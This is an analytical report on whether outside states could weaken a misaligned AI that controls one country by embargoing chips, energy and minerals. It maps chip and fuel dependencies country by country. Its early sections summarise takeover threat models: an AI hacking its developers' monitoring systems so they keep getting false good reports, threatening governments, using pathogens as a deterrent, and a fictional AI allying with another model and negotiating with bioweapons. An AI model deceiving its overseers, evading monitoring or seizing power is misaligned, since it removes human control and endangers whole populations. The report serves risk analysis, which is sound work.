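# Semiconductor and energy supply chains as a limit on a country captured by AI

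## The scenario and the argument about supply chains

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might come to control the government, armed forces and main industries of a single country while every other government stayed independent of it. Much of the writing on the danger of such systems instead assumes that people will either keep control of AI or lose it everywhere. An AI that captured one country would gain a territory and a workforce, but it would also depend on that country's foreign suppliers. No country makes advanced computer chips alone, and many also import fuel and minerals. Other governments might therefore be able to weaken the AI by refusing to sell to the country it controls.

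In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large state can turn its smaller partners' dependence on trade into political power, as Akimitsu (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few suppliers provide each input to AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied similar reasoning to a takeover of the whole world. It argued that an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself, because people run the power plants, make the spare parts and hold in their heads much of the knowledge that chipmaking requires. An AI that captured only one country would still have a population to work for it, so it would risk losing only the goods and skills that come from abroad.

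### How an AI could come to hold a country

In a 2023 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman gave a detailed account of how an AI could gain physical power. His account starts in the data centre, where the programs that train an AI, monitor it and limit what it may do all run on computers. An AI good enough at hacking could take over the machines that its developers use to supervise it, and the developers might not notice. If they didn't notice, they would keep receiving good reports and keep building chips, factories and robots for a system they no longer controlled.

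At that stage people can still destroy the servers. According to Shulman, the AI remains vulnerable until it has either an industrial base that works without human help or control over the society around it. It could wait for its owners to finish a largely automated army, which would then ignore their orders. If it had to act earlier, it would favour methods that need much knowledge and little equipment. Shulman's examples are theft by hacking, which could pay for hired help, and engineered pathogens, which could deter a government from bombing the data centres.

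An AI that had escaped its developers could also offer technology to governments that lag behind, in exchange for server farms, robot factories and workers. It could threaten leaders who refused. Shulman named North Korea, Russia and China as possible takers. He compared this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local allies made up most of the invading force and later lost their own independence. When Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish, Shulman answered that each would have to consider that another might accept the deal first.

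Patel also asked whether the AI's reliance on complex global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought supply chains would do little to hold back an AI that stays hidden, because the whole world would be building what it needs. If the AI shows itself early, they add "some constraints", chiefly because large server farms are easy to find. He thought the concentration of chipmaking was most useful for regulating AI before such a scenario began. An AI in open control of one country falls between his two cases because it has shown itself but already has the backing of a state.

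The closest published story to that middle case is *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A misaligned American system called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and allies itself with China's leading model, which comes to control a substantial part of China's military technology. Agent-4 later publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States threatens any host with trade restrictions, and its closest allies join an economic quarantine. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, use Agent-4 anyway. The crisis peaks within weeks, before anyone's stocks can run out, and ends in a negotiated settlement. The story illustrates how capture and embargo might arise together, but as fiction it is not evidence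 about which side would win a long embargo.

An AI could hold a country while still depending on people. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, distinguished between holding power and being self-sufficient in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots behind them, that could keep multiplying if every human died. She notes that an AI could hold power firmly long before that, while people still did key physical work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), accepts that, in theory, an AI could make a society's decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces carried them out. He guesses that this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

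Their refusal would matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, which keeps governments at least partly tied to human interests. An AI that could do the security work itself would weaken that tie. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns of a parallel risk from humans, that a small group or one person could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy.

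### Terms, and why chips matter

A captured country is a state whose government, armed forces and main industries follow the aims of a misaligned AI, whatever its officials say. The outside states are all those the AI does not control. An embargo is a coordinated refusal to sell or ship certain goods and services to one country.

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. It combines logic circuits, fast memory that feeds them data, and packaging that joins the two. Large models need many such chips. In Shulman's example, the model's weights take up 80 terabytes and each chip has 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one copy takes 500 to 1,000 chips. The chips need steady electricity, and they wear out after about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. People or robots have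 to repair the power lines and buildings. To run more copies of itself, an AI would eventually need more chips. Making and running those chips requires quartz mines, plants that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, machines that print circuits on the wafers, and new power stations.

A chokepoint is a production step with so few suppliers that they can stop the steps that depend on it by withholding their output. Price is a poor guide to chokepoints, which Akimitsu shows with a standard result from economics. When the price of an input rises by 1 percent, the cost of the finished product rises by 1 percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If an input accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip and its price goes up tenfold, the chip costs 0.9 percent more, assuming the chipmaker uses the same amount. But if the input disappears and has no substitute, the chipmaker can't make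 the chip. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from China.

An embargo on a very small import could stop a very large industry, but a captured country could afford to pay smugglers many times the normal price for that import.

Endurance time is how long a cut-off country can keep an activity going with the equipment and stocks it already has. Replacement time is how long it needs before it can make a missing input, or a workable substitute, at home. Both vary within a country. For example, a data centre that already has its chips may run for years after the cutoff, while a half-built one will never receive the deliveries it is waiting for.

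### The five premises

Few authors have written about an embargo on a captured country, and none of those above sets out the whole case for one. Put together from its parts, it needs five premises:

1. The captured country needs goods that it cannot make.
2. Its stocks will not carry it for long.
3. Losing the goods costs it enough to matter.
4. Outside states can withhold the goods together, and can hold out.
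5. Replacing the goods at home takes longer than the stocks last.

The premises about time involve three quantities, all counted from the day of the cutoff: endurance time (*E*), replacement time (*R*) and how long the outside states hold together (*H*). The shortage begins at *E* and ends at *R* or *H*, whichever comes first, so it lasts min(*R*, *H*) − *E*. If that is zero or less, there is no shortage. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has spare parts for one year, needs six years to make its own, and faces a coalition that lasts four. The shortage would last three years. If the coalition lasted two years longer, the shortage would last five years, but a coalition that lasted beyond that would not extend it, because the country would by then be making its own parts.

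The argument fails if the country can make everything it needs, because outside states then have nothing to withhold. For advanced chips, this seems the least likely way for the argument to fail. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that even the United States, home to many of the leading design, software and equipment firms, relies heavily on Asia for chip fabrication, memory and packaging. Self-sufficiency is more plausible for fuel, because some countries export it.

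Large stockpiles would only delay the harm from losing imports, but the delay could be decisive. An ordinary besieged state uses its reserves while it waits for relief, whereas a captured country would use them for research and factories meant to end its need for imports. A larger stockpile therefore makes it more likely that the country can replace those imports before its reserves run out.

An embargo could also hold perfectly but change little if the cost premise fails. The country might, for example, fall back on older chips or move chips from consumer services to the AI's own projects, and the shortage would affect its citizens long before it affected the AI.

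If the embargo leaks, the goods still arrive, but later and at a higher price. The outside states then lose trade for a smaller effect. The embargo may even hurt them, since it gives the captured country early warning, so it can start replacing its imports while it can still buy the machinery to do so.

The last premise depends most on views about AI itself. If the country can replace its foreign supplies before its stocks run out, it never feels the shortage. Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will reach a stronger milestone, needing no human labour at all. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. A captured country could manage with less capable AI, because it has human workers. Shulman raised the possibility of compact, flexible factories, built with technology developed by an advanced AI, that would be worse than today's specialised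 supply chains but could still make parts faster than their own wore out. Some who expect AI to bring very fast growth think such an economy would soon make up for the loss of foreign suppliers.

### What an embargo might achieve

The most ambitious aim is to stop the AI altogether. This would require cutting off the data centres' electricity, cooling or spare parts for longer than the country could manage with improvised substitutes. Refusing to sell new chips would not stop the AI, at least for several years, because the existing chips would keep working.

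Slowing the AI's growth is a less demanding goal. Without new chips, the country's compute, its total capacity to train and run AI systems, would stay the same or shrink. Its AI could still become more capable through better software. Shulman observed that a software improvement makes every existing processor more useful, while a better chip design helps only chips not yet made. Cotra expects an AI population to eventually use up the gains from software alone and then need more hardware. How soon a chip embargo slowed the AI would therefore depend on how much room for better software remained when it began, which nobody outside the captured country could measure.

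Keeping the AI weaker than everyone else is a relative aim, so outside states can achieve it even while the captured country grows, provided they grow faster. Suppose they start with three times its compute and double theirs every year while it adds none. After three years they have 24 times as much. This advantage is useful only if they also have AI systems they can trust to use it. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a similar gap leads the misaligned AIs to negotiate. They put their chance of taking over at 10 percent and expect to fall behind the American model, which has far more compute, if they wait. They also have biological weapons by then, and the deal gives them three quarters of outer space. An embargo that achieved only relative weakness would leave the outside states facing an armed opponent whose prospects got worse each year.

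### Whether outside states would know

All five premises depend on the large assumption that outside states know an AI controls the country. Shulman expected an AI to begin in secret if it could, because its chips are easy to find and destroy early on. A hidden AI could also stockpile supplies and start work on substitutes years before anyone thought of cutting it off, so its endurance time would be longer and its replacement time shorter when the embargo began.

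*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, offers some evidence on how officials behave when they do not know who is attacking them. It describes four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody could say who was behind it. Players saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, and in that case they wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They recognised that they could hardly do both. They learned only in the second half of the game that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled.

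The exercises were small, and they tested one government's response to a cyberattack, which is a simpler problem than a coalition's response to a captured state. A captured state would probably be harder to recognise, since the same ministers and ambassadors could keep appearing in public and denying everything. In the AI Futures scenario, governments disagree even after formal tests. American evaluators conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, while most Chinese experts lean towards thinking that their own AI, which is quietly steering them, is better aligned than its American rival. Other governments suspect that Washington shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve American dominance, and a government that believed this would see an embargo as an ordinary trade war.

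## Which countries make which parts of an advanced chip

The first premise, that a captured country needs goods it cannot make, holds for advanced chips in every country today. The historian Chris Miller said that neither the United States nor China is anywhere near self-sufficient in chip technology, in a talk summarised in *AI Supply Chains* (2026) by RIETI, a Japanese policy institute. But countries differ greatly in what they would lose if cut off from foreign suppliers, and their shares of each market are often a poor guide to that loss.

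### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs the Blackwell processors, which are typical AI chips, but owns no chip factories. Its engineers describe what a circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core intellectual property. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives American firms 96 percent of the market for EDA software and 52 percent of the market for core intellectual property. Arm, a British firm with a Japanese owner, has another 43 percent of the core intellectual property market. Lin's figures date from about 2021. A December 2025 count in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* combines the two markets and gives the United States 68 percent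 of them, along with 51 percent of chip design.

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds chips on it in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, print a pattern on the photoresist, and etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves exposed. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for the printing machines, says in its *Strategic report* that a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and can take up to six months to become finished chips.

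Japan is the main source of wafers and photoresist. Miller said nobody could make AI chips without two Japanese companies: Shin-Etsu, which makes both materials, and the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. By Lin's count, Tokyo Electron and another Japanese firm, Screen, sell 96 percent of the machines that apply photoresist to wafers and develop it after printing. The printed pattern comes from a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. Japanese firms supply 53 percent of advanced masks, American firms 40 percent and Taiwanese firms 7 percent.

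Lithography is the printing step, and it sets a limit on how small the transistors can be. ASML gives the smallest feature that a machine can print as

CD = *k*₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and *k*₁ stands for other refinements of the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and so print finer patterns. ASML's newest EUV machines also raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which by this formula shrinks the smallest feature by 40 percent if *k*₁ stays the same.

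ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines. DUV machines still print most layers, and fabs commonly use both kinds on the same advanced chip. ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in DUV. But according to Lin, Nikon has only 9 percent of the market for immersion machines, the most precise DUV type, and ASML has the rest.

American and Japanese firms make most of the other machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, have 91 percent of the market for plasma deposition, a common way to lay down films. American firms also sell 84 percent of the tools that etch conducting materials, while Tokyo Electron sells 60 percent of those that etch insulating ones. Evertiq puts the United States' share of all chipmaking equipment at 47 percent, Japan's at 26 percent and the European Union's at 18 percent.

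The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make Blackwell processors for Nvidia. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips, those made with the newest processes, at more than 90 percent. Taiwan also makes nearly all the processors that train AI, though TSMC has begun to produce advanced chips in Arizona. TSMC took 75 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung of South Korea took 6 percent and SMIC of China 5 percent.

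An AI processor would often sit idle if it had to fetch its data from ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Only three companies sell it in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 percent and 33 percent of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

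TSMC mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, an advanced packaging method it calls CoWoS. The company raised its target for CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. Other Taiwanese firms, including ASE and SPIL, also do advanced packaging. China leads assembly, testing and packaging with 30 percent, and Taiwan has 28 percent, according to Evertiq, but those figures cover every kind of chip and are a poor guide to AI processors.

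Server makers then mount the finished unit on a circuit board, next to ordinary chips that manage its power and connections. A shortage of these cheap chips can also stop production. Miller gives the example of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. It lost access to its own packaging plants in China, which disrupted car factories on several continents.

### Who builds an EUV machine

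ASML assembles EUV machines in the Netherlands, but much of what goes into them comes from Germany and the United States. One machine costs up to $250 million, and the later models contain up to 700,000 components from about 800 suppliers, according to Maremonti.

A laser from the German company TRUMPF fires at droplets of molten tin and turns them into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors from another German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, to direct it onto the mask and then onto the wafer.

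Some of the American parts are just as central. ASML develops and makes light sources in California, according to its *San Diego at a glance*. The same site builds the modules that refill the EUV source, according to an ASML recruitment page, *No two days are alike in this fast-paced precision cleanroom environment*. In Wilton, Connecticut, ASML builds the "top module", which holds the mask and moves it during printing.

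A captured Netherlands could finish only those ASML machines for which it already had all the parts. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML warns investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a long time. The country would also lack many of the component designs, because ASML relies on its suppliers to design components as well as make them. It would keep the engineers who know how the parts fit together, but they would have to recreate German optics, German lasers and American light sources before they could build another machine.

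If the AI captured the United States instead, it would control the factories in Wilton and San Diego. Outside states could offer to keep buying the modules made there, but the AI would have little reason to sell unless it got something it needed in return. Without the modules, ASML would use up its stock, and world production of EUV machines would stop.

The outside states would probably restart production of lithography machines before the captured United States could. ASML owns the American factories and presumably has their designs in the Netherlands, and it already manufactures in Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States would have to replace the German optics and lasers and the Dutch final assembly, and it would know less about how to do so.

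### When a large market share means dependence

A country depends on a supplier if it has no other source and could not create one in time. Market share does not measure either condition. Japan makes 88 percent of wafer handlers, the equipment that moves wafers around a fab. But Lin notes that they are fairly simple and that five other countries also make them, so losing the Japanese supply would cause only minor disruption.

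EDA software is a weak chokepoint because, as Lin points out, it is easier to move and copy than machinery. A captured country's chip designers would already have the software on their computers, and an AI skilled at hacking could probably disable the licence checks or steal newer versions. But the country would lose the developers' support, which matters most when designers move to a new manufacturing process.

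Small shares can also be misleading, particularly when a category is broad. By Evertiq's count, Japan has only 12 percent of chipmaking materials, less than Taiwan or South Korea, but that share includes Shin-Etsu's products, which Miller considers indispensable. China has 24 percent of all wafer fabrication, more than any other country in the count, but hardly any at the leading edge. TSMC's share depends heavily on what analysts include. Zeng expected it to reach 44 percent in 2026, in a wider market that also includes companies that make chips they design themselves.

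These percentages don't show whether any company other than TSMC could make a Blackwell processor. Intel and Samsung both began selling chips made with their 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's first such product was due in the third quarter. But a chip's layout is designed for one company's manufacturing process, so Nvidia would have to rework its designs before another company could make them. That company would also need a good yield, the proportion of its chips that work. Counterpoint Research still considers yield the main obstacle to Samsung winning more orders for advanced chips.

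Before relying on a new supplier, a chipmaker has to qualify it by making trial wafers and checking that enough of the chips work. Short tests can rule out bad materials. But if a full production run takes up to six months, a trial that ends with finished chips can too, and two in a row can take a year.

New machines take longer. ASML introduced its main EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. It shipped the first production model of its newest EUV generation in April 2025 and expects high-volume use to begin in 2027. ASML is the most experienced supplier in the world and was working with customers who wanted the machines, so a newcomer with unproven equipment would probably need more time.

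An established rival can grow quickly, as Samsung did in the HBM market. Its share rose from 15 to 33 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while SK Hynix's fell from 64 to 50 percent. A buyer that lost SK Hynix might therefore get a good part of its supply from Samsung within a year or two, if Samsung had capacity to spare. But a country that South Korea refused to supply would lose both South Korean firms, whose combined share rose from 79 to 83 percent over the same year.

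Market shares by company can also mislead readers about where chips are made. Micron is American, but it has long made much of its memory in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore. A captured United States would keep Micron's headquarters and many of its engineers but could lose much of the company's output.

### Why a fab still needs the makers of its machines

A captured Taiwan could keep making processors after an embargo began, because the machines already in its fabs would still work. The embargo would start to hurt only as those machines wore out or lost precision. Lithography, etching and deposition tools all need regular calibration, replacement consumables, software updates and repairs, according to *USMCA Enters Annual Review* by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. TrendForce doubts that other repair companies could fully replace the original makers, because the machines contain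 precision components and proprietary software.

ASML's machines print using software that calculates corrections for each exposure from measurements of the wafers, and the company says the finest features would be impossible to print without it. A captured country would keep the versions it had, but it would have to write its own corrections whenever it changed the process or fitted a part that behaved differently from the original.

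ASML fills more than 99 percent of spare-parts requests within 24 hours from stocks close to its customers, according to its *Customer support*. A captured country could seize any stock inside its borders, but fabs that can count on next-day delivery have little reason to keep large reserves of their own. TRUMPF reports that its EUV laser is available more than 99 percent of the time. When a laser does stop, TRUMPF relies on a service network and ready spare parts.

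China is the closest real case. In 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in those fabs to calibrate tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. Some experts think that without this support all the tools would be inoperable within a year.

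ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop so soon. Most of the service engineers in China are Chinese, and some work for local subcontractors. If the foreign firms left, the fabs could hire these engineers. ASML sends specialists from abroad for certain jobs, but the fabs could do most of the routine work without them.

Parts would be harder to find. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and replacements usually come from Gigaphoton in Japan or Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers instead, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many other parts. Chinese toolmakers are at or near the level that advanced chips require in etching and deposition, though they could not quickly replace every foreign machine. They are much further behind in lithography. ChinaTalk suggests that if the ASML machines failed, advanced chipmaking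 in China might stop for some years.

American toolmakers are barred from servicing China's advanced fabs, yet those fabs have kept operating, and SMIC reported record revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence that fabs can do without their suppliers, because SMIC's revenue includes older fabs that the American ban does not cover, and the advanced ones still had Dutch and Japanese help. McGuire (2025), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, argued that components and servicing from allied countries help China keep its advanced machines running. McGuire was calling for tighter controls, but the claim fits what ChinaTalk describes.

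Experienced chipmakers may need less help than the toolmakers' own accounts suggest. According to Chamberlain's (2016) slides for an industry talk, less than 2 percent of chip equipment in South Korea was under a service contract. However, Chamberlain also notes that customers in Asia almost expect service, so some of them may have received it without a separate contract. The slides also predate the use of EUV machines in mass production.

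Engineers can keep some chipmaking machines running for decades. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 systems, a model from the early 1990s, are still in use. Some suppliers had ended their support and engineers who knew the machines had retired, so ASML has spent about ten years redesigning obsolete electronics, recovering lost documents and reverse-engineering parts. A captured country could try the same, but ASML was working on a much simpler machine than an EUV system and still had help from the original optical and mechanical suppliers.

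This evidence suggests that losing access to parts would hurt a captured country more than losing access to people, especially parts for lithography machines. The country might also face sabotage. Miller observed that virtually all modern industrial equipment can receive software updates remotely. If that includes a fab's machines, their makers might be able to disable them from abroad. An AI that foresaw this would disconnect the machines beforehand and give up the updates.

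### What each captured country would keep and lose

The table shows what each of the six main countries would keep and lose if an AI captured it and the rest of the world refused to supply it. These entries are inferences from present trade, since none of the industry sources was written with a captured country in mind. The "lose" column includes goods and services that the country now imports and could no longer get. Anything a country keeps still depends on spare parts. The last column assumes that the captured country also stops exporting.

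| Captured country | What it would keep | What it would lose | What outside states would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and design software; most kinds of deposition tool and many etching tools; some leading-edge fabrication | New EUV and DUV machines; Japanese wafers, photoresist and coating machines; most HBM; most advanced packaging | Most deposition tools and their spare parts; American modules for EUV machines; updates to design software |
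| Taiwan | Leading-edge fabrication and advanced packaging on installed machines; some chip design, masks and materials | New lithography, etching and deposition machines; Japanese photoresist; most HBM; updates to design software | Nearly all AI processors; most advanced packaging |
| Netherlands | Final assembly of lithography machines; some older kinds of chip | German optics and lasers; American light sources and mask stages; every advanced chip | All new EUV machines and most new immersion DUV machines, with their servicing |
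| Japan | Wafers, photoresist and masks; coating machines; many etching tools; some DUV machines | EUV machines; most kinds of deposition tool; leading-edge processors; most HBM; updates to design software | Nearly all coating machines; many of the wafers, masks and photoresists |
| South Korea | HBM and some leading-edge fabrication on installed machines | New lithography, etching and deposition machines; Japanese photoresist; fabrication and packaging by TSMC; updates to design software | About five sixths of HBM |
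| China | Older kinds of chip; ordinary memory; ordinary packaging; many etching and deposition tools | New foreign DUV machines, with servicing and spare parts; HBM; updates to design software (it already lacks EUV machines) | Much ordinary packaging; many older kinds of chip |

All six countries would lose something that an AI accelerator needs, so the premise holds for each, but the consequences would be very different. A captured Netherlands would be the easiest to keep weak. It has a monopoly on EUV machines, the most important in the industry, but no fab that could use one to make AI processors. The AI would have only the chips already in Dutch data centres. Outside states would get no new EUV machines, but they would still have those already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

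A captured Taiwan would be a much harder case. It would have the best fabs in the world but little HBM to go with their processors. The outside states would have the HBM but would be left with few fabs that could make the processors. They could turn to Intel, Samsung and TSMC's plant in Arizona, so they would probably recover first, but for a time the embargo would do little to widen their lead in compute.

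South Korea comes closest to making both the processors and the memory that accelerators need. Samsung makes 2-nanometre processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a captured South Korea might produce complete accelerators for as long as its chipmaking machines lasted. They would probably be worse than Nvidia's and more often faulty, but the AI might accept that.

A cutoff would change the least for a captured China, because other countries already refuse to sell it EUV machines and some of the best AI chips. Its remaining imports are mostly DUV equipment, which it buys in large amounts. It bought most of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. It imported 95 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025, while its own industry aimed to build about five immersion machines in 2026, according to TrendForce's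 *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Cutting off new machines, spare parts and servicing would therefore hurt the Chinese fabs that make its most advanced chips, but China would still have the large stock of machines it has already imported.

The United States would be the hardest country to cut off. It would lose its suppliers of lithography machines, photoresist and most HBM, and it could not make Nvidia's designs in the quantities that TSMC does. But the fabs in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American deposition and etching tools. Those tools need American spare parts, which the AI could stop shipping as soon as the embargo began.

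## Imported energy and minerals

The first premise is weaker for fuel than for chips. The United States and Russia produce more energy than they use, and China could run most of its power stations on its own coal. A fuel embargo would mainly threaten a captured country that imports most of its energy, such as Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. Minerals are a more mixed case, because the United States lacks several metals that China refines and China is short of helium and the purest quartz.

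### What AI needs from the energy system

Data centres can run equally well on electricity from gas, coal, sunlight or uranium. Oil matters less directly, because few large economies generate much of their electricity from it. It fuels the lorries, ships, mining machines and armies that the rest of the economy depends on, and many data centres keep a day or two of diesel for backup generators. An oil embargo would therefore hurt a captured country's transport long before it cut off the AI's power.

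Data centres used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Even if the share were several times higher in a captured country, its government could cut off homes and other industries first. To stop the AI by withholding fuel, outside states would have to deprive the country of nearly all its electricity.

Chip factories are particularly vulnerable to power disruptions. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers in its machines.

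### Who depends on imported fuel

The figures below are approximate and describe the years just before the 2026 war in the Gulf. Nuclear power counts as domestic even where a country imports its uranium, because a reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel.

| Country | Net imports as a share of energy use | Main sources of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | About 95 percent | Imported gas (nearly half) and imported coal |
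| Japan | About 85 percent | Imported gas and coal; some nuclear and solar |
| South Korea | About 80 percent | Imported gas and coal; nuclear (nearly a third) |
| Netherlands | About 70 percent | Wind and solar (about half); gas |
| China | About 20 percent | Domestic coal (over half); hydro, wind, solar and nuclear |
| United States | None (net exporter) | Domestic gas; nuclear, coal, wind and solar |
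| Russia | None (net exporter) | Domestic gas; nuclear, hydro and coal |

Taiwan is the most exposed, largely because it cannot easily store gas. It imports liquefied natural gas (LNG), which needs expensive tanks that keep it at about −162 °C, and it lacks the large underground stores that some countries use for ordinary gas. Its rules have required only about 11 days of LNG in reserve. Coal can be stored in open heaps, and Taiwan has usually held about six weeks of it, along with four months or more of oil. It closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025. If every delivery stopped and nobody cut consumption, Taiwan would lose nearly half its electricity within two weeks and most of the rest within two months.

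Even then, the AI might keep some electricity. Renewable sources produce about an eighth of Taiwan's supply, slightly more than TSMC uses. An AI willing to cut off electricity to homes and hospitals could direct that share to data centres and a few fabs, but it would need batteries for windless nights and would still need people fit to work.

Japan and South Korea also store only a few weeks of LNG and coal, but before the war each had more than six months of oil. After a total cutoff, South Korea's reactors would give a captured government there much more electricity than one in Taiwan would have.

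Underground reservoirs in the Netherlands can hold several months' worth of gas, but they help only if they are filled in time. In September 2026 Europe's gas stocks were at their lowest in years, according to Offshore Engineer's *LNG Prices Projected to Spike; European Stocks Dwindle* (2026). Import statistics also leave out the huge Groningen gas field, which the country shut because extraction was causing earthquakes. The field still holds a great deal of gas, and an AI indifferent to earthquakes might try to reopen it.

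China imports more than 70 percent of its oil, but an oil embargo would not stop its data centres, because oil produces almost none of its electricity. Imports meet only about a tenth of China's coal demand, and gas, around 40 percent of which is imported, has a minor role in its power stations. An embargo would hurt Chinese airlines, lorries, chemical plants and armed forces. Analysts usually put the country's oil stocks at three to four months of imports, and electric vehicles are gradually reducing its need for fuel.

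American power stations get their gas by pipeline from domestic wells and large underground stores. The United States therefore has nothing like Taiwan's 11-day limit, and foreign governments could not create one by refusing to sell it gas.

### Transformers, turbines and batteries

A country with plenty of fuel may still lack the equipment to turn more of it into electricity. Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and data centres, are the clearest American weakness. The United States imports most of them, and buyers often wait two years or longer for delivery. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan sell most of the world's large gas turbines. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and solar panels.

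Transformers commonly last for decades, so cutting off supplies of this equipment would mainly hold back new data centres. A captured government could take some equipment from factories it had closed, though many of the largest transformers are built for a single site. Of the countries in the table, China would lose least because it makes all three kinds of equipment at home, even if its largest gas turbines are not the best available.

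### Gulf gas in 2026

The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how an importer copes when a major fuel supplier disappears. In early March QatarEnergy, Qatar's state gas company, stopped producing LNG after Iranian drones attacked its plants. Qatar lost about a fifth of its export capacity to Iranian strikes, according to *Катар предупредил о продлении ограничений на поставки СПГ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

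Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, was the much larger obstacle. Iran lifted its blockade in June, when it agreed to extend an April ceasefire, but declared the strait shut again within days, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). By the end of August, Qatar had exported 18 cargoes of LNG, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026).

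Oil got through more easily than gas. MarineLink reports that Qatar's neighbours secretly shipped some of their oil out, and by October Gulf oil shipments were recovering while Qatari gas shipments were not, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). An embargo on a captured country might likewise stop more LNG than oil, since LNG needs special ships and terminals that are hard to hide.

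On 5 December QatarEnergy's chief, Saad al-Kaabi, said the company would keep extending force majeure, the contract clause that excuses a supplier from deliveries it cannot make. He added that the disruption would delay Qatar's new LNG plants because equipment for them could not get into the country.

The war removed a fifth of the world's LNG supply, according to The Straits Times' *A $9.4 billion fuel bill sees developing Asian nations sour on LNG* (2026). Asian buyers lost contracted cargoes and had to buy on the spot market, where sellers take the best current offer. Costs for the region's developing countries more than doubled.

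Taiwan had been getting roughly a third of its LNG from Qatar, but its domestic supply was stable in late July, five months into the war, with little effect on consumers, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026). *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026) reports that the state energy company CPC had hoped for Qatari cargoes from early September. The strait was still closed at the end of that month. The government proposed a package worth US$19.8 billion, nearly 70 percent of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

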